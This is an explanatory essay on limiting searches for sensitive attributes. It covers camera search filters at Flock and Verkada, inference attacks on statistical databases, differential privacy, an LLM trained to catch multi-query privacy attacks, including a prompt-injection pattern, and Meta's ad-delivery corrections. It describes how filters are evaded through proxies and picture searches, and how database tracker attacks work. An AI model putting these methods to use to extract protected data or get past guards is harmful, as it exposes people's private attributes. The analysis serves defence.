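Flock's FreeForm tool raises a different problem, because the officer's words are the query. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* gives the example "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat". The software searches video from connected cameras for matching people and can send an alert when a new match appears. Flock says it doesn't use facial recognition. An officer can't replace this description with "investigation", because the software would then have nothing to look for.

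In July 2026, 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* described data showing that police had used Flock to search for people at least hundreds of times, and that some searches mentioned a person's race or signs of political affiliation. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026) quotes one search that begins "white woman wearing grey shirt, blonde hair". It also reports that Flock denies anyone can use the tool to search by race, ethnicity, religion or nationality.

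WIRED's reporters later reconstructed part of the interface from the code that Flock sends to officers' browsers. According to TechRadar's account of their work, Flock blocks some search terms related to race, ethnicity and religion. The software also warns that AI can make mistakes and tells officers that they are responsible for their searches.

Blocking certain terms restricts a tool much less than making it unable to search by race. The log records that an officer searched for a white woman, but not what the software returned. Flock may have added some of its blocks after that search. Flock has also said that its licence-plate cameras do not identify race, gender or ethnicity, which may be true but doesn't establish what FreeForm can find in video.

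A race filter that rejected the words "white" and "black" would make Flock's FreeForm search nearly useless for finding cars or clothes. One of Flock's own example searches is "white sports car with a racing stripe", and one officer searched for a man in a black T-shirt. The filter therefore has to identify which noun the colour describes, and also handle "pale woman", "woman, white" and misspellings.

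Officers can also describe a proxy, such as an object that indicates a person's beliefs. Barrientos reports in *Flock Safety's Fake Police Unit Searched Real City Cameras* that Flock itself used a fictitious police account to search live cameras in Georgia and Texas for religious symbols and political stickers. A filter that blocks the words "Muslim" or "Jewish" doesn't block a description of a headscarf or a skullcap.

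Police may have good reason to mention race in a search when it is part of a specific description. A witness may describe a robber as a white man in his thirties with a grey shirt and a limp, which fits few people, whereas "Black man" on its own fits a large part of a city's population. A model that reads the entire query could allow the first search and reject the second, while a word filter treats them alike. But police could get around this by adding a few invented details to a search that is really about race.

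### Verkada's word list and its picture search

Verkada, which sells security cameras to businesses and schools, has published more about how it filters such searches. Its *AI-Powered Search Moderation Policy and FAQ* prohibits searches for people by race, ethnicity, nationality or religious belief. It also prohibits subjective descriptions such as "attractive" or "wealthy", names of public figures, sexual content and slurs.

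A text query passes through two checks. Software first compares it with a list of banned words and phrases in the supported languages. If it finds a match, it rejects the search and hides any results. Verkada also sends the query to OpenAI's moderation service, and Verkada's *AI-Powered Search User Guide* says the reply is either "pass" or "fail". This service is a guard model, so it may catch a phrase that isn't on the list.

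Verkada says its engineers classify thousands of test queries as appropriate or inappropriate to improve the rules, and that they can update the blocklist in minutes. Filtering text makes such quick updates possible because nobody has to reprocess any video. The company also says it has avoided moderation so strict that the search becomes less useful. It publishes no figures for how many prohibited searches get through or how many harmless ones the filter rejects.

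The user guide unintentionally shows how easy proxies are to find. Searching for a "wealthy" person is forbidden, but the searches the guide suggests to shops include a person holding a Gucci handbag and a person wearing a Louis Vuitton or Armani sweater. These are reasonable ways to look for a particular shoplifter, but they would also find customers who look rich.

Picture searches leave a larger gap because the moderation that Verkada describes applies to words. A Verkada user can upload a photo to find similar people, vehicles or objects, or click "More Like This" beside any result. Neither search contains any words. A user could search for "person with a backpack", choose a result that shows someone of a particular race, and ask for more like it. The matches might resemble the backpack, the clothes, the person's skin colour or all of them. The guide suggests using picture search to help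 identify people whose faces are blurred or only partly visible, so the search clearly uses much more than the face.

### Can an index leave race out?

A system can leave an attribute out of its index instead of filtering queries for it. Verkada's older search, in which users choose from a fixed list of criteria such as shirt colour, works more like this. If the software stores only the criteria on such a list and race isn't among them, users can't search for race however they word the query, just as they can't read a column that the clinic's database doesn't have.

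Free-text search uses a different kind of index. Verkada explains that its model learned from pairs of images and text, moving related pairs closer together and unrelated ones further apart. The model turns each image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and stores it before anyone searches. It then turns the user's words into a vector of the same kind and looks for the closest images. A common measure of closeness is

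score = u · v,

where u is the vector for the text, v is the vector for the image, and both have length 1.

These numbers don't have labels such as "shirt colour" or "race" that a developer could delete. If the training captions mentioned people's race, the model probably learned to represent it, along with hats, bags and other things the captions described. A user can find "person in spiderman costume" even though nobody planned for that search, and the same flexibility makes unwanted searches possible.

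A developer could try to remove race from the vectors afterwards. Suppose that one direction d in the vector space, also of length 1, captures the difference between images of people of two races. The developer replaces each image vector v with

v′ = v − (v · d)d.

A query that points exactly along d then gets the score

d · v′ = d · v − (v · d)(d · d) = 0

for every image, so it can't rank one person above another. Unlike a word filter, this would also apply to picture searches, provided that the software treats the uploaded photo in the same way.

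Race is unlikely to lie along a single direction. The remaining numbers still encode hair, clothing and perhaps the neighbourhood in the background, and a query can combine these. To find d, the developer would also need photos labelled by race, and more of them to check that the removal had worked. Removing d could make racial searches less accurate, but it would not provide the guarantee that a missing column does.

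A stronger design would let officers search in free text, but the cameras' software would index footage only by a fixed set of fields, such as clothing colour, bags and vehicle type. A language model would translate the officer's sentence into those fields, much as a text-to-SQL model translates a question into columns. For "white woman in a grey shirt", the model could search for the grey shirt but would have no field for race. It should tell the officer that it had dropped "white".

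| Design | A search that names race | A picture instead of words | "Person in spiderman costume" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the text | blocked if the filter recognises it | no words to check | works |
| Race direction removed from the vectors | probably less accurate | probably less accurate | mostly works |
| Fixed fields without race | no field to search | reduced to the same fields | fails unless somebody added a field |

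An index can leave out race and still accept free-text questions, but only if it searches fixed fields instead of matching images to arbitrary descriptions. Fixed fields may be enough for a shop or a school. Police have a better case for open-ended search, because a witness may remember only an odd detail that no developer anticipated.

Even a fixed index doesn't hide race from the person using it. An officer who searches for grey shirts still sees the pictures and can pick out the white women by eye. But this is slow, and the officer can't set an automatic alert for every white woman who passes hundreds of cameras. To prevent this sorting altogether, the cameras would have to keep no pictures of people.

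Wyoming lawmakers considered a rule of that kind in the autumn of 2026. The bill Lartey describes would ban plate cameras from capturing anything except the plate. That alone would not keep sensitive facts out of the records, because a car that stops near the same mosque every Friday can reveal its driver's religion as clearly as a sticker. The bill would also require police to delete each record within three minutes unless it was relevant to an active investigation or the car was violating a law. This would leave too little history to show where most people go each week.

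## Inferring a protected value from permitted queries

Like a car's weekly stops near a mosque, separate database answers can add up to a sensitive fact. Suppose again that the clinic lets its billing clerk see patient counts by diagnosis for a monthly report. She can work out one patient's diagnosis from two of these counts. She first asks how many patients have HIV:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM visits WHERE diagnosis = 'HIV';`

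The answer is 2. She then asks the same question but leaves out visits on 9 March:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM visits WHERE diagnosis = 'HIV' AND visit_date <> '9 March';`

The answer is 1. She knows from her invoices that Peter Novak was the only patient that day, so he must have HIV. Neither query names him, and the clinic's rule permits both.

Even if a rule allows a column only inside aggregates, a single query can reveal one person's value. For example, Lena Hart is the only patient in postcode 1090, so the average age there, 52, is her exact age. A column policy such as PCC-SQL's can't detect this because it checks only the query, and the number of people included in an average depends on the data.

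Computer scientists recognised this problem in the 1970s. Denning and Denning's *Data Security* lists access controls and inference controls as separate safeguards. Inference controls stop users from deducing confidential facts from a series of statistics. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton's *Secure Databases* (1979) explains that access controls are unsuited to this because they do not record what information a user has already received.

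### Minimum group sizes

To prevent this kind of inference, a database can refuse any statistic about fewer than k people. It also has to refuse statistics about more than n − k of its n people, because a user could otherwise find one patient's value by subtracting the total for all the other patients from the total for everyone.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), showed that these limits don't work. Their example is an invented university department with 12 employees, where Dodd is the only woman who is a computer science professor. With k = 2, the database refuses to give her salary. But it gives the total salary for all five women, $90,000, and for the four who are not computer science professors, $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

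A new subtraction of this kind has to be worked out for each person. Denning and colleagues also found a method that works for everyone in a database. The user picks any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members, which they call a general tracker. If q is a count or a total, its value for a forbidden group C is

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T).

The first two terms count the members of C twice and everyone else once. The last two count everyone once, so only C is left. When C is a small group, all four groups are large enough for the database to answer.

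In the example, T can be the men. The database gives these totals:

| Group | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Men, or Dodd | $119,000 |
| Women, or Dodd | $90,000 |
| Men | $104,000 |
| Women | $90,000 |

The first two totals add up to $209,000 and the last two to $194,000, so Dodd earns the difference, $15,000. In a hospital with 10,000 patients and a minimum group size of 100, any group of 200 to 9,800 patients would work as T, so "all men" would probably qualify.

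Finding a description that fits only one person is often easy too. Denning and colleagues cite a study of a medical database in which ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. They concluded that very strict size limits could make a database useless for statistics without securing it. Their method requires exact answers and data that don't change between queries, but many databases meet both conditions. Microsoft's fixed query tools don't prevent the simpler subtraction, which needs only filters and sums.

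### Too many answers, too accurate

A database could make each answer slightly wrong to keep users from inferring a protected value. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studies how wrong the answers have to be. It models a database as a list of ones and zeros, with one digit for each person. In a clinic's database, a 1 could mean that the patient has HIV. A user can choose any group of patients and ask how many of them have a 1.

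Suppose that an attacker could ask about every possible group, and that every answer was within E of the truth. She then looks for any list of ones and zeros that fits all the answers to within E. Her list may contain mistakes, but there is a limit to how many:

1. Take the patients who have HIV but have a 0 on her list, and let m be their number.
2. The true count for this group is m, while her list gives a count of 0.
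3. The database's answer was within E of both numbers, so m is at most 2E.
4. By the same argument, at most 2E patients without HIV have a 1 on her list.

Her list therefore has at most 4E mistakes. With 1,000 patients and answers off by up to 10, she gets at least 960 patients right.

Nobody could ask about all 2^1000 groups, but Dinur and Nissim's main result is that asking about a manageable number of randomly chosen groups is enough to reconstruct almost the whole list, provided the errors are much smaller than √n. For 1,000 patients, √n is about 32, but the result doesn't show that errors of that size are safe, because it only describes how the necessary noise grows with the size of the database.

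Systems that add noise without a formal guarantee can also be vulnerable. Diffix is a query system that combines minimum group sizes, noise and rounding. In *QueryCheetah*, Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye (2024) automatically found ways to infer people's attributes from Diffix, even after its developers had added defences against earlier attacks.

A clinic that needs only a monthly report can avoid most of this risk by publishing a fixed table instead of letting staff choose their own statistics. Stevanoski and colleagues point out that a data owner is unlikely to publish two figures that differ by one person. It can still happen by accident. If Novak is the only new patient in March, anyone can learn his diagnosis by comparing the February and March tables.

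### When a refusal gives the answer away

The database could instead give exact answers but keep a record of them. Auditing software checks each new question against the earlier ones and refuses it if the combined answers would reveal a protected value. It would refuse the clerk's second count, for example, although a refusal can itself reveal the value.

Even a simple size rule, such as withholding any count below 2, has this flaw. Suppose the clerk asks for the number of patients with HIV and gets 2. She asks again without the visits on 9 March, and the system withholds the answer. If Novak didn't have HIV, she would still get 2, so the refusal reveals that he does.

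Auditing software can leak in the same way. Let A, B and C be the numbers of times three patients have stayed in hospital. A user asks for the highest of the three and gets 9. She then asks for the highest of A and B. If that is also 9, the answer doesn't reveal any patient's exact number, so the software gives it. If it is lower, the answer would reveal that C is 9, so the software refuses. But the user can work out why it refused, so she learns that C is 9 anyway.

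A refusal can reveal several values at once. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example in which a user learns that three numbers add up to 15, and the software then refuses to give the highest. If the highest were 5, giving it would reveal all three numbers, while any other value would reveal none of them exactly. The user can therefore conclude that all three are 5.

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, prevent refusals from revealing protected data by having the software choose whether to answer or refuse without looking at that data. It bases the choice only on the earlier questions, the answers it gave and the new question. The user has this information too, so she could predict every refusal and learns nothing new from one.

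In the hospital example, the software checks every set of values for A, B and C whose highest is 9. In some of these sets, the highest of A and B is below 9, so answering the second question would reveal that C is 9. The software therefore refuses to answer it, whatever the real values are. The drawback is that the software also refuses when the answer would have been harmless.

Refusing whenever some possible answer would reveal a value is especially restrictive for yes-or-no facts, such as whether a patient has HIV. A count for any group might be zero or the whole group, and either would reveal every member's status, so the software must refuse even the first count. Kenthapadi and colleagues also offer a looser standard, under which answers may change the probability of a sensitive value only slightly, and show how to audit sums under it.

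It can also be hard to see what a set of counts reveals about yes-or-no values. Suppose queries show that exactly one patient has HIV in each of three groups: W, X and Y; Y and Z; and X and Z. If X had it, Z would not, so Y would have it too, which contradicts the first count. X therefore doesn't have it, so Z does, Y doesn't and W does. If the values were amounts of money instead, the same three totals would fit many different combinations.

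### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds enough noise to hide what any one person's record contributes. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork describes it as an answer to a problem that remains even when an organisation fully controls who can access its data and for what purpose. The definition goes back to *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity* (2006). A system M that answers partly at random is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

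P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S).

When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, so any given answer is almost equally likely with either database. Seeing the answer therefore reveals very little about that person.

The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. One person's record can change a count by at most 1, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough.

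Suppose the clinic sets ε to 0.5, so the noise has an average size of 2. The clerk already knows every diagnosis except Novak's, which she considers equally likely to be HIV or something else. The true HIV count is 2 if Novak has HIV and 1 if not. If the system returns 3, the noise was 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Noise of 1 is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely as noise of 2, so she should now put the probability that Novak has HIV at about 62%. No answer to this question could raise that probability further.

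Subtracting two counts doesn't work well either, because each has its own noise. The difference has a standard deviation of 4, while Novak's record changes it by only 1.

The clerk could try to remove the noise by asking the same question 100 times and averaging the answers. The system could store its first answer and repeat it, but a reworded question may lead to a different query with the same meaning. Differential privacy therefore uses a privacy budget, which limits the total ε of all answers. Ten answers with an ε of 0.1 each use up a budget of 1, and the system then stops answering. If each answer uses a fixed amount of the budget, the refusal to answer depends only on how many questions people have asked, so it reveals nothing about the data.

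A smaller ε makes each answer less accurate. In tests by Liu and colleagues, answers were off by about 10 on average when ε was 0.1 and by about 1 when ε was 1. An error of 10 makes a count useless in a clinic with five patients, but it hardly matters in a health authority's report on 2,000 people with HIV.

Users also want to keep asking questions after the budget runs out. According to Stevanoski and colleagues, Amazon's data clean room and a LinkedIn service reset their budgets every month, which can invalidate the guarantee in the long run. If a service allowed an ε of 1 each month and the same person's record stayed in the data, the total ε after a year would be 12. The definition would then allow an answer to be e^12, or about 163,000, times as likely with one version of the record as with another, which is practically no protection.

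Differential privacy can't help with questions about one person. When Dr Osei looks up Maria Keller's diagnosis, the answer depends entirely on her record, which the noise is meant to hide. Even for the yes-or-no question "Does Keller have HIV?", a system with an ε of 1 could guarantee at most about a 73% chance of a correct answer. Invoices, prescriptions and appointment lists also need exact facts about individuals, so the clinic still has to decide who may see what.

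Adding noise also does not prevent inferences from facts about a group. A noisy report could still show that nearly all of a large HIV service's patients have HIV, and anyone who knew that Keller was a patient there could infer that Keller very likely does too. A ranking system can also learn from permitted data to use facts such as where someone is treated as proxies for a protected value.

### Training a model to notice a series of questions

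For exact answers, the clinic might want a rule about combinations, such as "nobody outside the HIV service may link a patient's name to an HIV diagnosis". A researcher could then list names for a mailing and diagnoses for a tally, but not connect them. Ordinary column permissions can't enforce this rule without blocking one of the two columns completely. SafeNLIDB, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2025, trains a model to apply such rules across a conversation.

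The model receives the schema, the rule in plain language, the earlier questions with their queries, and the new question. It writes out its reasoning about privacy and labels the request safe or unsafe. It then reasons about the SQL and writes a query. In deployment, ordinary software can withhold the query if the label is "unsafe".

Llama 3 70B wrote privacy rules for 2,000 artificial databases and many of the query sequences that would break them. The researchers added harmless sequences, for a total of 28,883 training examples with one to three questions each. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on these examples, then on pairs of each model's own correct and wrong attempts. If only the privacy reasoning or only the SQL was wrong in an attempt, they replaced the other part with the correct version so that the model would learn from the actual mistake.

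The team's own benchmark, ShieldSQL, has 540 conversations, which computer science students checked by hand. The unsafe ones follow nine patterns. The table shows these patterns, adapted to the clinic, and the percentage of conversations that each model judged correctly.

| Pattern | Example | Llama 3 8B | The same model with SafeNLIDB | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | names with diagnoses | 50.0 | 97.8 | 86.7 |
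| Complement | all patients, then those without HIV | 52.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Linking in steps | visit dates with diagnoses, then who came on 9 March | 32.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Extreme value | the oldest patient's diagnosis, then the oldest patient's name | 63.3 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
| Shifted boundary | diagnoses for two ranges that differ by one patient | 41.5 | 95.1 | 63.4 |
| Arithmetic | totals that differ by one patient | 53.3 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
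| Prompt injection | a false statement that the rule has changed | 54.6 | 81.8 | 57.6 |
| Trial and error | one patient number after another | 38.1 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| Distraction | unrelated questions in between | 52.8 | 63.9 | 41.7 |
| Harmless conversation | diagnoses without names | 57.3 | 84.3 | 90.7 |

Learned judgement can help detect linking in steps. Each of the two questions may be acceptable on its own, so a control that checks queries one at a time would allow both. The trained model caught 96% of these conversations, up from 32% before training.

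It was less reliable on arithmetic attacks, the pattern closest to the clerk's two counts, and missed a fifth of them. It also missed more than a third of the attacks hidden among unrelated questions, which a determined user could easily add. Each pattern has only a few dozen examples, so small differences between the rows don't mean much.

The trained model also wrongly rejected about 16% of harmless conversations. Only 34% of its SQL queries for ShieldSQL's harmless questions returned the right result, up from 27% before training.

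On SecureSQL, an earlier benchmark that some of the same researchers helped to build, training reduced the share of direct requests that the Llama model caught from 74% to 45%. Its overall accuracy still rose, mainly because it recognised 79% of safe questions as safe, up from 44%. It also caught 70% of attacks that require reasoning, up from 57%. A clinic that replaced its database permissions with this model would therefore have worse protection against the simplest requests, which a column grant always blocks.

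Software can also check a whole conversation. Liu and colleagues tested a program that rejected any conversation in which a query contained a sensitive column or value. On the benchmark's reference queries, it caught 80% of the arithmetic attacks, the same as the trained model, and 69% of those hidden among unrelated questions, slightly more than the model. But it rejected 40% of harmless conversations. On this evidence, the model's main advantage over the program is that it refuses fewer legitimate users.

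The program caught no more than 43% of any pattern in queries that Llama 3 70B wrote. Some of the misses may not have been leaks, because a wrongly written query might not have touched the sensitive data.

Both the program and the trained model need the relevant earlier questions to detect this kind of inference. The clerk could ask for the full HIV count today and for the count without 9 March in a new conversation tomorrow, or have a colleague ask the second question. SafeNLIDB would then receive only one harmless-looking question at a time. To catch this, the clinic would need to keep a shared record of its staff's questions and check each new one against it. That record would also show whose illnesses the staff had been asking about.

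## Housing ads on Facebook after sensitive targeting options were removed

Unlike the clinic's clerk, who combines permitted answers on purpose, a machine-learning system can pick up a protected attribute from permitted data without anyone intending it. Housing ads on Facebook are an example. Advertisers query users' records by describing who should see an ad, though they never see the records themselves. In 2019 Facebook agreed to remove the options that described people by protected characteristics. Advertisers could then no longer ask for a white or male audience, but Facebook's own software could still produce one.

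### Options that advertisers lost

Facebook advertisers could once choose from drop-down menus that included race, gender, religious affiliation and age, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. They could also draw a red line around an area on a map and exclude everyone who lived there. In 2016, ProPublica reported on the potential for discrimination, and in March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit brought by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others.

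The new rules covered ads for housing, jobs and credit. According to Search Engine Journal, advertisers could no longer target these ads by age, gender, ZIP code, "multicultural affinity" or any detailed option that appeared to relate to a protected characteristic. Software from Meta (formerly Facebook) can apply the limits, according to the company's developer documentation. It generally fixes the age range at 18 to 65+, sets the gender to "all" and widens the area around a chosen location to a required minimum.

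Removing these targeting options creates a structural refusal, because a landlord who wants only young male tenants has no way to enter that request. But the ad must first be identified as a housing ad. Meta requires advertisers to declare this and also reviews ads itself, mostly automatically, so the block depends on a judgement about each ad's content.

The rule also restricts options based only on their names. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), which carried over the 2019 limits, bars options whose names describe protected groups or appear to be associated with them. An option with a neutral name can stay, even if nearly everyone it selects belongs to one group.

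### Audiences that resemble a list

Advertisers could also use a tool called Lookalike Audiences to upload a list of customers and have Facebook find similar people. For housing ads, Facebook replaced this tool with a modified version called Special Ad Audiences. If a landlord's tenants are mostly white, the people who most resemble them online will probably be mostly white too, even if the tool doesn't use data on race.

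Sapiezynski and colleagues tested Facebook's Lookalike and Special Ad audience tools in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019). They gave both tools the same source list of 10,000 Black people and estimated how much each resulting audience overlapped with two lists from North Carolina, one of 900,000 Black people and one of 900,000 white people. The Lookalike audience contained 61% of the Black list and 16% of the white one, so a Black person was nearly four times as likely as a white person to be in it. The Special Ad audience was only slightly less skewed.

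The pattern held when the researchers drew new source lists at random. They still call their results suggestive rather than conclusive, because most of each audience probably lived outside North Carolina, where they could not measure it.

### Who sees an ad that targets everyone

An advertiser who avoids these tools and targets everyone still leaves Facebook to decide which of those people see the ad. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain that Meta holds an auction each time it can show a user an ad. The ad's score in the auction is

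total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The estimated action rate is the probability that this user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The advertiser usually sets only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each user. If the software has learned that people like this user rarely click on such ads, the ad will tend to lose the auction and the user won't see it.

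In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues studied how Facebook chooses which users in a targeted audience see an ad. They ran ads in pairs with the same targeting, so that differences in who saw them came from Facebook's choices rather than the advertiser's targeting. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so they built audiences in which a viewer's location indicated race. They found that an ad's content and budget both contributed significantly to the skew in who saw it, even when the targeting was highly inclusive.

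In a later study with a similar design, Imana and colleagues advertised a hair product stereotypically associated with Black women to a list with equal numbers of Black and white people. Without any correction, 60 to 65% of the ad's showings went to Black users.

### Deleting the column

An invented example shows how this can happen without a column for race. Suppose 1,000 users fit the targeting for a housing ad, half from group A and half from group B. In the past, 3% of group A and 1% of group B clicked on similar ads. Facebook has deleted the group column, but its model still receives each user's postcode and whether the user follows a local radio station. The model estimates a click rate for each combination of the two from past clicks.

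| Postcode | Follows the station | Group A | Group B | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1040 | yes | 280 | 30 | 2.8% |
| 1040 | no | 120 | 70 | 2.3% |
| 1070 | yes | 70 | 120 | 1.7% |
| 1070 | no | 30 | 280 | 1.2% |

If the budget covers 310 people, the model picks the first row, and 90% of the audience comes from group A. That share would have been 100% with the group column and 50% with a random choice, so deleting the column removed only a fifth of the skew. If the budget covered 500 people, the model would add the second row and the share would fall to 80%.

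Facebook could delete the postcode too. The model would then choose from the station's 500 followers, 70% of whom belong to group A. That is an improvement, but each further interest that differs between the groups would raise group A's share again, and a real model has far more than two facts about each user.

### The Variance Reduction System

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta and settled the same day. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, it was the first US government case over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics themselves, a stronger claim than that they used proxies. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page on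 the case.

Meta also agreed to stop offering Lookalike and Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which corrects delivery while an ad is running:

1. It works out the eligible audience, which consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People who see more ads count for more.
2. Once enough people have seen the housing ad, it estimates the mix of sexes and races among the ad's impressions. An impression is one showing of the ad to one person.
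3. It compares the two mixes.
4. It raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to bring the mixes closer together, and then measures again.

The comparison uses a measure called variance, which differs from the usual statistical one. If e is a group's share of the eligible audience's impressions and d is its share of the ad's impressions, then

variance = ½ Σ |e − d|,

where the sum runs over all groups. In the example, the eligible audience is split 50/50 and the ad's audience 90/10, so the variance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4), or 40%. That is the share of impressions that would have to move from group A to group B.

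The part of the system that adjusts bids receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, but not the user's race or sex. It has learned from past data whether a higher or lower bid is likely to help. In the example, it would bid less for station followers in 1040 and more for non-followers in 1070. VRS can therefore reduce the skew using the same kind of proxies that caused it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using the demographic attributes directly.

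### Targets, results and an outside test

In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance stays within 5% or 10%. The targets rose in three stages during 2023. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it, and the department approved the choice. The table combines the targets with results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023, 2024) for ads with more than 1,000 impressions.

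| Variance | Target for April 2023 | Result, January to April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods, including the slightly lower targets for smaller ads. But Guidehouse calculated these results from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse tested Meta's method on synthetic data and had no records of individual users from real campaigns.

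Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS). They bought 36 pairs of ads, for products such as hair care, golf and insurance, and spent $20 on each ad. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and left the other undeclared. Without VRS, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs that measured it. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was mostly below 5% even without VRS.

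The researchers couldn't see Meta's benchmark, so they estimated it from the average audience of their VRS ads. This method almost guarantees that those ads look close to the benchmark. The more convincing evidence is that very different ads reached audiences with a similar racial mix under VRS. For example, the share of the hair ad's impressions that went to Black users fell to 43 or 44%, close to the 42% average for all the VRS ads.

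On average, an ad with the VRS correction reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of the six comparisons for the hair ad, fewer people in both groups saw it with VRS. Fair housing law is meant to open up opportunities, so this "levelling down" is a serious flaw. It also seems avoidable, because when Imana and colleagues tried splitting the advertiser's budget instead, the ads reached more people in every group than they did with VRS, and cost less.

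The settlement's targets also have gaps. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out that they count impressions rather than people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. Large and small ads also count equally. The 81% target for race would therefore let Meta leave the largest 19% of ads uncorrected. Using a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that this could exempt 79% of all impressions, but they don't show that Meta did it.

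Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair ad as a job or credit ad, 55 to 60% of its impressions still went to Black users, not much less than without VRS. They tested only one ad this way, but the result fits what the civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told PropPublica after the settlement. He said that eliminating algorithmic bias had been "a question of will", never of feasibility.

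### After June 2026

The agreement was set to run until 27 June 2026. As of November 2025, the Clearinghouse's record of the court docket showed no filings after January 2023, so neither side had asked the court to extend the agreement or end it early. Unless either side did so later, Meta's duties to limit targeting, run VRS and submit to outside review ended on 27 June 2026. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's ads.

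Meta may have kept VRS running voluntarily, as it did for job and credit ads. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023), Meta's own account, has no update after December 2023, and the Justice Department's case page dates from January 2025, so neither shows whether VRS is still running. If it is but the reviews have stopped, nobody outside Meta will have regular figures on whether it works.

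### Estimating race in order to protect it

Removing an option from a menu requires no knowledge of anyone's race. Finding out whether an ad's audience is skewed does, and Meta doesn't ask its users for their race. VRS takes sex from users' profiles, but it has to estimate race, which it does from surnames and postcode areas with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. In simplified form, the method calculates

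P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and a postcode area has 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents. Multiplying the two percentages for each group gives 0.018% for Black people and 0.004% for white people, so someone with that surname in that area has about an 82% probability of being Black. Meta counts a person as belonging to a group if the probability exceeds 50%. A higher threshold would be more accurate but leave more people unclassified.

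The privacy objection is that Meta infers a sensitive attribute that people chose not to give it or were never asked for. If Meta kept the estimates, a hacker could steal them, an authority could demand them, or Meta could later use them to select audiences by race, which the 2019 settlement was meant to prevent. The estimates are also wrong for some people. In the EU they would probably count as special-category data, because they reveal ethnicity through a combination of two ordinary facts.

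In response, Meta limits the data it stores and the results it releases. Guidehouse reports that Meta's user database contains neither self-reported nor inferred race. VRS uses race only in audience-wide totals. Meta adds noise to those totals under differential privacy and leaves out audiences too small for the noise to protect. These safeguards are sensible, but the software still has to estimate each person's race before adding up the totals, and users have to trust Meta to discard the individual estimates.

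The noise also makes the results harder to check. In Guidehouse's synthetic data, it raised the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cut the share of ads within the 5% threshold from 54% to 33%. Noise tends to raise variance because variance cannot be negative, so if an ad's audience matches the benchmark perfectly, any noise makes it look skewed. The noise therefore doesn't generally improve Meta's compliance figures. But a single measurement of one ad is unreliable, since one ad's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% across 30 runs on the same data.

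The Fair Housing Act also covers colour, religion, disability, national origin and whether someone has children. The limits on targeting options apply to all of these, but the settlement required VRS to correct only for sex and estimated race or ethnicity. Correcting for religion or disability in the same way would require Meta to estimate which of its users are Muslim or disabled.
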